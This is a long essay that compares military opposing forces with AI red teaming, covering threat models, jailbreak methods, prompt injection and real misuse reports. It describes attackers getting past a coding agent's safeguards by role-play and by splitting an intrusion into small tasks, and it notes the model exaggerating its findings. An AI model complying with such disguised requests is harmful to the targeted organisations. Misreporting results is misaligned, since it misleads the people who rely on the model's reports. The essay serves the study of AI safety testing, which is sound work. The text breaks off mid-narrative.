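# Realism and usefulness in AI red teaming, with lessons from military opposing forces

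## What a mock adversary is for

An opposing force, or OPFOR, is a military unit that plays the enemy in an exercise. It may be a regiment with tanks in a desert, or a few officers commanding an army in a computer simulation. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems or plans with the organisation's permission, then reports how it got through. An AI red team is a set of people or programs that attack an AI system to find how it fails, with the authority of its developer or an outside evaluator. The defender is the side under test, which may be a brigade, a guard force, or an AI model together with its safeguards, the measures that should stop people from misusing it.

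Whoever runs such an exercise has to decide how far the mock adversary should behave like the real one and how far it should do whatever makes the exercise useful. NATO's working definition of an opposing force includes both aims. Squadron Leader Colin MacPherson developed it for an exercise in 2012, when NATO had no official description of the role. Colonel Peter Teeuw of the Netherlands Army, a former head of the opposing-force branch at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, considers it still valid. It defines an opposing force as coherent military and political activity that creates a "realistic, dynamic, and challenging" enemy, so that the commander in training can meet agreed training objectives and "demonstrate competence and confidence". Realism here serves the training, but demonstrating competence sounds more like passing a test. The definition leaves open whether testing or training should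 take priority when an enemy strong enough to test the commander would also ruin the training.

### From Prussian war games to AI models

In 1812 Georg Leopold von Reisswitz presented a tabletop war game to the king of Prussia, and in 1824 the Prussian army adopted an improved version by his son. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to these pieces. The younger Reisswitz added an umpire, who took written orders from both sides, moved the pieces, and showed each side only the troops it could plausibly see. In modern exercises, this job belongs to a control cell, the staff who set the rules and decide what each action achieved.

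In manoeuvres before the Second World War, American soldiers wore red or blue armbands, and the two sides otherwise looked almost identical. In 1947 the Army introduced Aggressor, the army of a fictitious country, with its own tactics, uniforms and weapons, and Esperanto as its language. Its soldiers were ordinary American troops on loan. The U.S. Army's field manual *Aggressor, the Maneuver Enemy* (1961) recommended an 18-hour course for them, with only four hours on Aggressor tactics. Aggressor fell into disuse during the Vietnam War. *101st Airborne Division Revives Aggressor Program (3 AUG 1972)* (Stewart, 2025) recounts that the division revived it in 1972 and that the Army had replaced it with the OPFOR programme by 1976. In the 1980s the Army modelled its opposing forces on the Soviet military and stationed permanent ones at its training centres, including the National Training Center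 in California, where the opposing force usually wins.

Red teams developed alongside these units. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US military in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists to attack their own networks.

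Red teaming came to AI late and then spread quickly. In 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) recommended red teaming for AI systems and observed that systematic stress-testing of systems in real use had only just begun. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in the field knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in computer security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes the order's definition: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

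That definition also mentions "adversarial methods", but it does not require any particular adversary. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) regard imitation of the adversary as the defining feature of red teaming, so they would find this definition incomplete. They compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on red teams that attack computer networks. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stage before an engagement, or the scanning and vulnerability analysis that network red teams describe. None of the network papers described an attack on an AI component. The comparison covers only published research, and companies may prepare more carefully than the papers suggest. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI developers have narrowed red teaming to a hunt for flaws in finished models. In their view, it began as a way to question the assumptions behind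 a plan, ideally before anyone built anything.

### Three purposes

Part of this disagreement comes from the fact that people use mock adversaries for at least three different things and often run them together.

Some exercises exist to make the defender better. The four core members of the team that revived Aggressor in the 101st Airborne wrote enemy scenarios around the training objectives of each exercise and then served on the enemy's staff. They wore black berets that marked them as advisers, so that they could teach soldiers on the spot how the enemy differed from their own side. No real enemy does this, but it suited an exercise meant to train the defender. Attacks on an AI model can serve the same purpose. Suppose testers find that a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language. The developer can write the refusals it wanted, add them to the training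 data and train the model again. The attack is then useful even if no criminal would ever have tried it.

Assessment, by contrast, is meant to find out how good the defender already is. In 1984 the US Navy formed a unit called Red Cell, which staged attacks on naval installations to test their security. Among the six AI exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, the closest parallel is Anthropic's work on its model Claude 2, which investigated risks to national security. The results of an assessment have to hold outside the test, so the attacks need to resemble the ones the model will face, and there need to be enough of them to support an estimate.

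An exercise can also search for weaknesses that nobody has thought of. After the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to challenge whatever its analysts believed. Anthropic attempted something comparable with an early version of Claude by paying crowdworkers to provoke many kinds of harmful behaviour, and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. A large number of attacks can make a search look more thorough than it was. Feffer and colleagues point out that some participants, working under time pressure, kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Thousands of attempts may therefore explore fewer kinds of harm than a few dozen by people with different expertise and more time.

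The same result can be more useful for one of the three purposes than for another. If one attack in a thousand gets through, someone searching for unknown weaknesses has found one and can count the exercise as a success. Someone assessing the model must also consider the 999 failures and whether a real attacker would make a thousand attempts. Someone training the model has one new example, which may not be enough to teach it anything general.

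The purpose of an exercise also affects how people behave. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning by Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people are likely to share less about weaknesses if their organisation treats it as one. Defenders who expect a grade have a reason to hide what a search is meant to find.

In the Aggressor manual, as amended in 1962, the Army at least kept its purposes together. There were four:

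- to add realism to training
- to add emphasis to intelligence training
- to give exercises a common and realistic basis
- to make soldiers aware of how potential enemies differed from US forces

Measuring the defender was not one of these purposes. AI developers have often been less clear about what their red teaming is for. Feffer and colleagues found its stated purpose "often vague", and they argue that offering it as a remedy for every possible risk verges on security theatre. They worked from public documents, so they could judge only what companies disclose, and they acknowledge that companies may be doing useful red teaming in private.

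### The parts of realism

Judging an exercise's realism on five separate points is more useful than calling the whole exercise realistic or unrealistic, as people tend to do. The points are who the attacker is and what he wants, what means he has, how freely he can act, whether the defender knows about the test, and what happens to the loser.

In FM 100-61, a later field manual, the U.S. Army distinguished two ways to set an opposing force's identity and goals. When troops rehearse for a particular war, the opposing force should portray a named foreign army as faithfully as intelligence allows. More often, they train against a composite of several armies, an "uncooperative sparring partner" that is "representative, but not predictive, of actual threats". AI developers make a similar choice when they write a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access,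 skill, time and money they have. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, broad targets such as "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones.

An adversary's means are its weapons, numbers, skill, time and access. The Aggressor manual describes ways to fake some of these. Trucks with loudspeakers played recorded gunfire to make a squad sound like a much larger force, and inflatable models stood in for equipment. This worked for intelligence training because the defender heard and saw something close to what a real enemy would have produced. An AI red team can have weaker or stronger means than a real attacker. Crowdworkers usually get a fixed amount of time and reach the model only through a programming interface, while expert testers sometimes receive a version with its safeguards removed. That is more access than an ordinary customer has, but it is about right for a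 model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards.

Freedom of action is the hardest part to grant in full. In Brundage and colleagues' description of red teaming, the attackers work under "some limitations to prevent lasting damage". Other limits protect the timetable. Teeuw recalls that in the first scenarios with an opposing force at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, the enemy was mostly an extension of the prepared list of events that staff feed into an exercise. The best-known dispute over such limits concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game in which the organisers restricted the enemy commander after his early success. The U.S. Army's stated ideal has stayed the same, and its *TTC Student Handbook* (2020) still describes the opposing force as a "non-cooperative, free-thinking"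 adversary.

Soldiers on manoeuvres know they are in an exercise, even if they do not know where the enemy is. Network defenders typically get notice of a penetration test, a planned attempt to break in, but not of a red team exercise. AI models pose an unusual difficulty because they may be able to detect from their input that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Exercises reproduce consequences less fully than any other part of a real conflict. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a red teamer whose attack on an AI model fails just tries another, whereas a criminal may lose an account or go to prison.

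An exercise at Fort Drum, New York, in March 2012 shows how far these parts can diverge. A brigade of the 10th Mountain Division that was due to deploy to Afghanistan fought an enemy that existed only in a computer. *MCTP trains Mountain Division brigade using "digital OPFOR"* (Crabtree, 2012) describes an opposing force that drew its tactics, weapons and capabilities from what the Army knew of potential enemies, planned its battle by the method any commander would use, and ran an information campaign against the brigade. In these respects it was a fairly faithful enemy. But the brigade's own commander had set the training objectives, and the opposing force always deliberately put flaws into its defensive plan that the brigade could exploit if its staff noticed them and reacted quickly enough.

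This makes good sense as training, because a staff cannot practise exploiting a weakness if the enemy never shows one. The brigade still had to find the weakness, and the opposing force had reason to fight hard elsewhere. "If I make a mistake it will cost ME," said Major Ronnie Cain, who led it. Crabtree notes that the exercise was less about grading the unit than about using staff skills. If the Army had treated it as a grade, the same flaws would have become a serious problem, because beating an enemy with a built-in weakness is poor evidence that the brigade could beat a sounder one.

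Whether time limits on crowdworkers are realistic also depends on whom the crowdworkers represent. Someone with an hour to spare is a reasonable stand-in for a bored or curious user, but a bad one for an attacker prepared to spend a month. Feffer and colleagues warn that under such limits, harms that require more complex attacks may go entirely untested. A developer that then cites the results as evidence that its model can withstand determined attackers may have missed the weaknesses that matter most to that claim.

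Which departures from realism serve a purpose, and which hide weakness? Brundage and colleagues came close to this question in 2018, when they listed as open questions what AI developers could learn from the history of red-team exercises, and whether such exercises can find most serious vulnerabilities or whether there are too many ways to attack. A red team can be unrealistic because it is too sophisticated, not only because it is too gentle. Majumdar and colleagues observe that real attacks on AI systems are often less sophisticated than the ones in academic papers, so a red team may be cleverer than the people it imitates and still miss the simple attacks they would use.

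## Choosing which attacker to imitate

An army has to learn how a foreign army fights before its own soldiers can imitate it. In the US Army, intelligence staff study foreign forces, write a doctrine for the opposing force to follow, and check from time to time that it still does. AI developers have far fewer past attacks to study, so they have to guess more about how attackers behave.

### How an opposing force learns its part

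In the 1980s the Army's main unclassified source on the Soviet army was a set of three field manuals. The Lightning Press' *FM 100-2 Series*, a publisher's history of the set, explains that the 1984 volume on operations and tactics drew on Soviet writings and other open literature, most of it about a possible war in Central Europe. The manual therefore used the Soviet forces facing NATO as a general model for Soviet forces elsewhere and for the armies of Soviet allies, so even a faithful copy of one army involved some extrapolation.

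According to the U.S. Army's *Opposing Force Operations*, the intelligence chief of the Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) is responsible for writing and approving the opposing force's doctrine, rather than the opposing force itself. A briefing by the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, the opposing force at the National Training Center, adds that TRADOC's intelligence staff verify the regiment's compliance twice a year. Individual scenarios need approval too. The Army's FM 100-61 tells trainers to write down the enemy's units, the area of operations, the political background and the events leading to war, and to submit all this to a validating authority before anyone plays the enemy. The units in training may also read the manual, but it warns them not to treat it as a rulebook that limits what the enemy can do.

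Equipment is harder to change than doctrine. A photograph in Soldier Systems' *Modernizing the Army's OPFOR Program to Become a Near-Peer Sparring Partner* shows soldiers at the training centre in 2017 driving "OPFOR Surrogate Vehicles", which stand in for foreign ones. In its briefing, the regiment says it is no longer a Soviet-based force with set patterns of operation, but it also lists Soviet models of truck and light vehicle.

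### From the Soviet army to a composite

The 1976 regulation behind the opposing-force programme named only the Soviet Union as a potential adversary for units to portray. The Army moved away from this model in stages. StrategyPage's *Peace Time* (2002) describes the doctrine of the early 1990s as a halfway step that kept Soviet-style tactics but concentrated on particular capabilities soldiers needed to train against. In 1999 the Army began to rewrite the doctrine completely, basing it on a mixture of real armies' tactics and equipment.

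The Army calls such an enemy "capabilities-based", because it represents a level of capability rather than a country. An early TRADOC draft offered a heavy package and a light one. In the later field manuals, the enemy country is called "the State", and trainers assemble its army from parts. They can give it tank armies and nuclear weapons, or mostly infantry with a few tanks and a militia. A third module covers insurgents, criminal organisations and other irregular forces. If a much stronger power intervenes during a war, the infantry-based army may switch to terrorism or guerrilla warfare to wear down that power's will, without trying to defeat its main forces.

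This flexibility was the main gain. Trainers could fit the enemy to the exercise without using classified information. StrategyPage adds that it was "so much the better" politically if the press could not identify the enemy as a particular country.

By using the State, a composite opponent, the Army gave up an exact match to any real enemy. Dunn (2020), an intelligence specialist at TRADOC, explains that the Army had never found a single real force with the equipment, organisation and tactics to challenge a brigade in every task it might have to perform. The composite combines the best tactical practices from around the world into what she calls an "optimized adversary", so it is deliberately harder to beat than the armies it draws on.

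A brigade can get good at its tasks by training against this enemy and still know little about how a particular army, such as North Korea's, fights. TRADOC therefore began a separate series of manuals on the tactics of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Dunn recommends them for mission rehearsals but not for general training, because one country's tactics may not test all of a brigade's tasks. The manuals also take time to produce. Dunn expected the Russian volume in late 2021, but Shephard Media (2024) reported its release in February 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

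The two approaches overlap in practice. When intelligence on a named enemy is missing, or too secret to use in training, FM 100-61 lets trainers fill the gaps with the parts of the composite that best fit what they know.

### Writing a threat model

An AI red team uses a threat model as a military opposing force uses enemy doctrine. According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), Google's AI red team starts an exercise by settling the threat model before it looks for ways to reach the attacker's goal. The team uses reports from Google's threat intelligence groups and reviews current research to separate practical attacks from those that are still too theoretical to carry out. Fabian and Rosenblatt acknowledge that real attacks on AI systems have been rare so far, so the team has much less history to work from than other security teams do.

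Microsoft's red team recommends starting with a harm that could happen in the real world and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). Their threat model has five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. The actor need not be hostile. In one operation, the team played distressed users to see how a chatbot would respond to someone who talked about self-harm.

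An assistant that reads and sends a company's email is a good worked example, because both Microsoft and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, use one. Both describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the assistant will read, making it act against its user. In Microsoft's version, hidden instructions in a scammer's email make the assistant show the user a malicious link. In CSET's, the attacker wants the assistant to send out private company data. The table develops CSET's version, with details of skill and budget invented for illustration.

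| Part of the threat model | Choice for this test | What the choice excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get customer records out of the company | Making the assistant say something offensive |
| Access | Can email any employee, but cannot see the assistant's replies | Typing to the assistant directly, or studying the model's weights |
| Skill | Writes convincing business email and knows roughly what the assistant can do | Writing software that searches for attacks |
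| Budget | Two weeks and a few hundred emails | Thousands of attempts an hour |

These choices determine much of the test. The testers have to put their attack in an email, and they succeed only if customer records leave the company. An attacker who cannot see the assistant's replies does not learn why an attempt failed, and most automated attack programs depend on that information. But if the company bought its assistant from a supplier that sells to anyone, the attacker can buy a copy and practise on it in private, so the limit of a few hundred emails matters very little.

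Imitating a different actor would require a different test. CSET points out that a tool for testing whether outsiders can trick such an assistant into leaking data will not fully represent the risk that the assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while working for an innocent user. CSET reviewed 23 tools for AI red teaming and found that each has a built-in threat model. A team that chooses its tool first is therefore also choosing much of the attacker it will imitate. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, runs a fixed set of prompts and concentrates on prompt injection.

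AI red teams have something like the Army's building blocks. Microsoft's team matches its techniques, where it can, to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods kept by the research organisation MITRE. But neither Microsoft nor Google describes having someone outside the red team regularly check that its imaginary attackers still resemble real ones, as TRADOC's inspection does.

### Too exotic

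Much academic work on AI red teaming concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Some of the best-known jailbreaks are strings of characters, often looking like gibberish, that make a model comply when added to a forbidden request. Programs search for these strings using the model's internal calculations, so the attacker usually needs full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give.

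Bullwinkel and colleagues doubt that many real attackers bother to compute their attacks. In Microsoft's operations, basic techniques often worked as well as computed ones, and sometimes better. One image-reading model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the same kind of request inside a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool an automatic phishing detector. Their makers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Jailbreaks written by hand also circulate much more widely on online forums than computed strings do.

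*How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 workshop talk, accepts that studying worst-case attackers "has its place", but argues that this work has taken over too much of the literature, with too little thought about whether the resulting jailbreaks matter for safety. It adds that researchers have mostly ignored attackers who work on a model over several turns of conversation, even though they are very common.

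*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) also argues that what a realistic attacker would do depends on their access. Someone who holds a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards with a little further training, so they would have no need to search for a string of text that gets past them. Someone without the weights has to use the developer's service, where the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. Many published attacks assume an attacker who has more access than a customer but makes less use of it than someone who had stolen the weights would.

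Evidence from ordinary users supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker than it looks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed a sample of about 104,000 conversations from the 2.2 million chatbot conversations collected. It compared jailbreaks with normal conversations on twelve measures, including vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was. Nearly all the differences were negligible. Even people at DEF CON did not write noticeably more complex attacks than the general public.

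But Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's were toxic. They did not look for attempts to get round a safeguard, so a polite request for help with a weapon could pass as normal conversation, and a request in code probably could too. The study is therefore better evidence about rude users than about skilled attackers. Much of its data also comes from 2023 and 2024, when people were attacking much weaker models.

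Skilled attackers sometimes abandon natural language. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Some came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and others from experts at the British and American government AI institutes. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the model's inputs and outputs. These people had permission to look for weaknesses, so their choices are not evidence of what criminals prefer. But their work shows that a capable person with no special access to the model can carry out a very strange-looking attack.

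### Measuring how unnatural an attack is

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose comparing jailbreaks on two scales: how far they depart from natural text, and how much computing they take to produce. For the first scale, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) in a trillion tokens of books, web pages, forum posts and computer code. The probability that token *b* follows token *a* is then

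P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

where C(a, b) is the number of times the pair occurs and C(a) the number of times *a* occurs. They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero.

The score for a stretch of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is the seventh root of the product of the inverses of the seven probabilities. This score, called perplexity, is high when the pairs are rare. The limit is 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of natural text. Roughly, a stretch fails if each token had, on average, less than one chance in 38,000 of following the one before it. Every stretch of an attack has to stay under the limit. The second scale is the number of arithmetic operations needed to generate the attack.

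Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five existing attacks to stay under the limit and tried them on ten fairly small models with public weights. The strongest, PRS, makes random substitutions in a string and keeps those that help. The limit reduced its average attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests on which it worked, only from 89% to 82%. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request in readable prose, averaged 13% with or without the limit. Strings found by machine could therefore look statistically normal and still succeed more often than attacks designed to read like human writing.

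An earlier workshop version of the proposal, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, was much more reassuring. It reported that even the best attacks, "when thoroughly adapted", struggled to exceed a 40% success rate against models with safety training, and concluded that models were less vulnerable in realistic conditions than people had believed. The final paper mentions that the team's first adaptations of PRS were weaker, and that the team improved them after talking to the attack's inventors. Those weak first attempts probably explain much of the earlier low figure, since a poor imitation of an attacker can easily make a model look safer than it is.

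The limit also measures only the text. It can exclude strings that almost nobody would write, but a real attacker would not necessarily send a message that passes.

### Too tame

Testers can also ask a model one stock forbidden question, once, in English. This is easy to run and repeat, but almost no serious attacker works this way. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) starts from the observation that single-prompt jailbreaks increasingly fail as models improve, while adaptive attackers, who revise each attempt after a refusal, remain a credible threat. A model can therefore refuse nearly every prompt on an old list and still comply after an attacker has made several attempts.

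Wang and colleagues give the same reason for preferring attacks that run over several turns. Models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks have remained highly vulnerable to attacks in longer conversations. Filters also catch single-message attacks more easily, and developers can often patch the weaknesses behind these attacks one by one. A long conversation gives a user more ways to shift the model's behaviour gradually, and features such as memory across conversations may add weaknesses that single-message tests cannot reveal.

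Stock questions also often imitate attackers poorly. Wang and colleagues observe that much of what models refuse to explain is already available in libraries and on Wikipedia. They also observe that products need different rules. For example, a writing assistant for novelists may reasonably produce scenes that a children's mathematics tutor should not. A question from a general list may therefore test a rule that the product does not have.

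Testing only in English is sometimes less of a problem than it sounds. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English after safety training in English alone, and found that refusals carried over "surprisingly well" to the other three languages. The team did not claim that this would hold for languages with much less training text.

### What detected attackers did

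Developers' reports on misuse can help check these guesses. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using its coding agent Claude Code to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

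The attackers got past Claude's training mainly by role-play, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Their software also divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Most of their hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs. Anthropic's account mentions no ciphers or machine-optimised strings, so a red team that specialised in those would have prepared for a different attacker. A test of single questions would also have missed the attack, because the harm was in the sequence of tasks. The sustained scale of the group's activity eventually exposed it.

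Claude also exaggerated its results. It sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. A realistic simulation of this attacker, at least as it stood in 2025, would need to include these exaggerations.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had sought help with writing malware, and a similar share with disguising files or code. Only 6.5% had used the model to move from one compromised machine to others inside a network. The share of users rated medium risk or higher on Anthropic's own scale rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.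 Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, so a threat model limited to experts would leave out many of the people in this sample.

By September 2026 the methods of the 2025 espionage group had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports the same way of operating in every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also describes attackers who used other people's accounts. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill the key's owner. This complicates the assumption that an attacker who makes too many attempts will lose access, because someone with a supply of stolen keys can carry on at the victims' expense and under their names.

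The report also describes a real attack similar to the email example. A Russian-speaking criminal put malicious instructions into the system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, and the system exposed its credentials, including keys for several companies' models. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker's final goal was to access an unreleased Claude model, but they never succeeded.

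Other attackers may not need to deceive a model. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, finds mostly old security mistakes when he tests companies' AI systems, such as giving a chatbot access to far more data than it needs. He sees prompt injection as the main new element. Van Tuyl works for a consultancy that sells such tests. The companies he sees build on other firms' models, so his experience is weaker evidence about the models themselves.

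Misuse reports cover only the misuse that someone detected. They would not include an attacker with a better disguise than the espionage group's, or most people who download a model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot watch them. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. It also says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Such reports can show that a method is realistic, but a method's absence from them does not show that it is unrealistic, and they are a poor guide to how common each method is.

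### An adversary stronger than any real one

If nobody can be sure what real attackers are doing, there is a case for preparing for a more capable attacker. The US Army does this by training against a composite enemy that uses the best tactics of many armies. A brigade that can cope with that enemy should have some margin when it meets one of those armies, even if the intelligence about that army was wrong.

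Another reason to imitate sophisticated attackers is that their methods may become common. The U.S. Army describes its opposing force as a composite of "current and projected" capabilities, and Google's red team likewise prepares for attacks that nobody has yet attempted. A red team that had dismissed the 2025 espionage group's methods as too sophisticated for ordinary criminals would have been out of date within a year, because those methods spread. Creo and colleagues found that real jailbreaks were simple, but they warn that this could change if researchers develop stronger attacks that ordinary people then copy.

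There is also a logical argument for giving a red team more abilities than a real attacker has. If the red team can do everything the attacker can, and even its best attack fails, then the attacker's will fail too. Boreiko and colleagues use this reasoning to set "an empirical lower bound for the model's safety", letting their attackers inspect the model's weights.

The argument depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. The red team must find the best attack open to it, and the 40% figure from the workshop shows how easily a capable team can miss it. The team must also have every option the real attacker has. A program that can inspect a model's weights but sends only one message has more access than a criminal but fewer options in conversation. Extra access also does not guarantee a stronger attack. Of the five attacks that Boreiko and colleagues compared, only GCG needed access to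 the model's internals. Before any adaptation, GCG averaged 28%, while PRS, which needed no such access, averaged 89%.

The main objection to a stronger-than-real adversary is that it takes effort away from likelier attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend prioritizing simple techniques and attacks on whole systems, because real adversaries are more likely to try them. They also consider it wasteful to test a small model with encoded messages it cannot decode. They argue that security work should make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. They cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. An attacker with unlimited resources would therefore always win, and testing against one would not help the developer choose which improvement to pay for.

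A defence can also look better than it is because it stops exotic attacks. The perplexity limit blocked the original versions of PRS and GCG, but PAIR's readable attacks worked as often as before on average, and an adapted PRS still worked most of the time. A developer that tested the limit only against the original PRS and GCG strings might conclude that it had solved the problem.

This objection is strongest when developers have little time and many obvious weaknesses left to fix. It is weaker when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, or when the developer plans to release the weights, which can't be withdrawn afterwards. Even Wang and colleagues, who want more realistic attackers, accept that testing with full access to a model can help a developer make it more robust before offering it as an online service.

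AI red teams could imitate several adversaries for different purposes, as the Army does, as long as they say which one they used. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers discuss how their red team differs from real attackers in resources, skill and motivation, and how the test environment differs from the real one. A report on the email assistant, for example, might state that the testers could read its replies but the scammer could not.

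## Free play, scripts and the control cell

The control cell, also called the white cell, decides what the opposing force can do once an exercise starts, however carefully the army designed that force. Its rulings can determine the result before either commander's decisions do.

The control cell first sets the scenario, including which weapons each side has and when they may fight, and prepares a master list of events to feed into the exercise. During play it does the job of the younger Reisswitz's umpire, usually with help from computer models. It also rules on requests for new events. Afterwards it brings the two sides together to review what happened.

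In Millennium Challenge 2002, the control cell refused to allow an attack that may have been perfectly realistic. The opposing force had asked to have terrorists shoot down an airliner that the US military had borrowed to carry its forces. To allow this, the cell would have had to rule on whether the attack succeeded, tell the American side, and rework the timetable of arriving forces. It refused because the computer running the timetable had too little spare memory for anyone to stop the timetable and change it.

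Armies have long disagreed about how to make such rulings. In the early Prussian war games, umpires worked out losses with dice and printed tables. This "rigid" method treats both sides alike, but it is slow, and the tables cover only what their author foresaw. In the 1870s some Prussian officers, notably Julius von Verdy du Vernois, dropped most of the dice and tables and let an experienced umpire decide. A "free" war game moves faster and copes better with surprises, but it depends heavily on the umpire's judgement and impartiality. Large modern exercises combine the two methods by using computer models, which are in effect enormous tables, and letting the control cell overrule them.

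In free play, both sides choose their own actions and either can win. In a scripted exercise, the control cell fixes events or outcomes in advance, or imposes them along the way. A free war game is different from free play because the freedom belongs to the umpire. Free play is possible even if every loss comes from a table, and an umpire with wide discretion can easily turn it into a script.

### The doctrine of free play

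The US Marine Corps wrote in *Warfighting*, its 1997 statement of basic doctrine, that "only in opposed, free-play exercises can we practice the art of war". Its reasoning was that war is a contest between independent wills, and a scripted scenario removes one of them.

Major Paul Croom, a Marine intelligence officer, complained in the Marine Corps Gazette (2019) that training often did not follow this doctrine. He noted that the Corps had buried the statement several paragraphs into a subsection on training and did not return to the subject. He wrote that the opposing force was too often a "doomed-from-the-start tactical aid", and that the script "drags the training audience to victory" even when the unit performs badly.

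Croom mostly blames a lack of people. A battalion's intelligence section may have to write the scenario, supply the enemy's intelligence staff and help run the control cell while doing its normal job for the unit in training. Other units are reluctant to lend their best people as role players. The enemy often has no vehicles and no need for fuel, food or water. Croom gives no figures for how many exercises have this problem, so his article is better evidence of its causes than of its extent.

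He also describes an attempt to do better, a free-play experiment that the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory ran in southern California in 2016 with a platoon-sized opposing force. The opposing force studied possible adversaries, wrote detailed personas for themselves, and looked for weaknesses to exploit in the American unit. Another 225 role players provided a population for both sides to deal with. The experiment exposed several weaknesses that came from the Corps' organisational culture. Because the troops were firing blanks, it still needed referees.

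An enemy can play freely and still aim to help train the defender. Croom's favourite comparison is with American college women's basketball teams that practise against men. The men copy the next opponent's tactics and make their own decisions on court. Their coach tells them to work on the women's weak points, but doesn't tell them who should win.

### Unified Vision 2001

The US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran an experiment called Unified Vision in May 2001. In its scenario, a terrorist group with global connections was based in an unstable, landlocked country. The attacks of 11 September came about 100 days later. "We nailed it pretty darned close," Dave Ozolek, one of the organisers, said of the scenario to Garamone (2002) in *Pre-9-11 Exercise Forecasted First War of 21st Century*, an article for the military's press service.

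The choice of enemy was impressive, but the control cell's rulings were less so. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the landlocked power. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials, the control cell told Van Riper at a crucial point that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. The American commander had never known where they were, but the control cell assumed that future sensors would have found them.

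Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the experiment had supported its ideas. Van Riper objected, and the command promised him that the next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise".

### The opening strike

That event was Millennium Challenge 2002, which ran from 24 July to 15 August and cost $250 million. It involved 13,500 people at nine sites with live forces and 17 with simulations. Congress had ordered the command to use both. The scenario was set in 2007, in a Gulf country resembling Iran or Iraq. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led Blue, the American side, with a staff of 350, and Van Riper led Red, the enemy, with a staff of 90.

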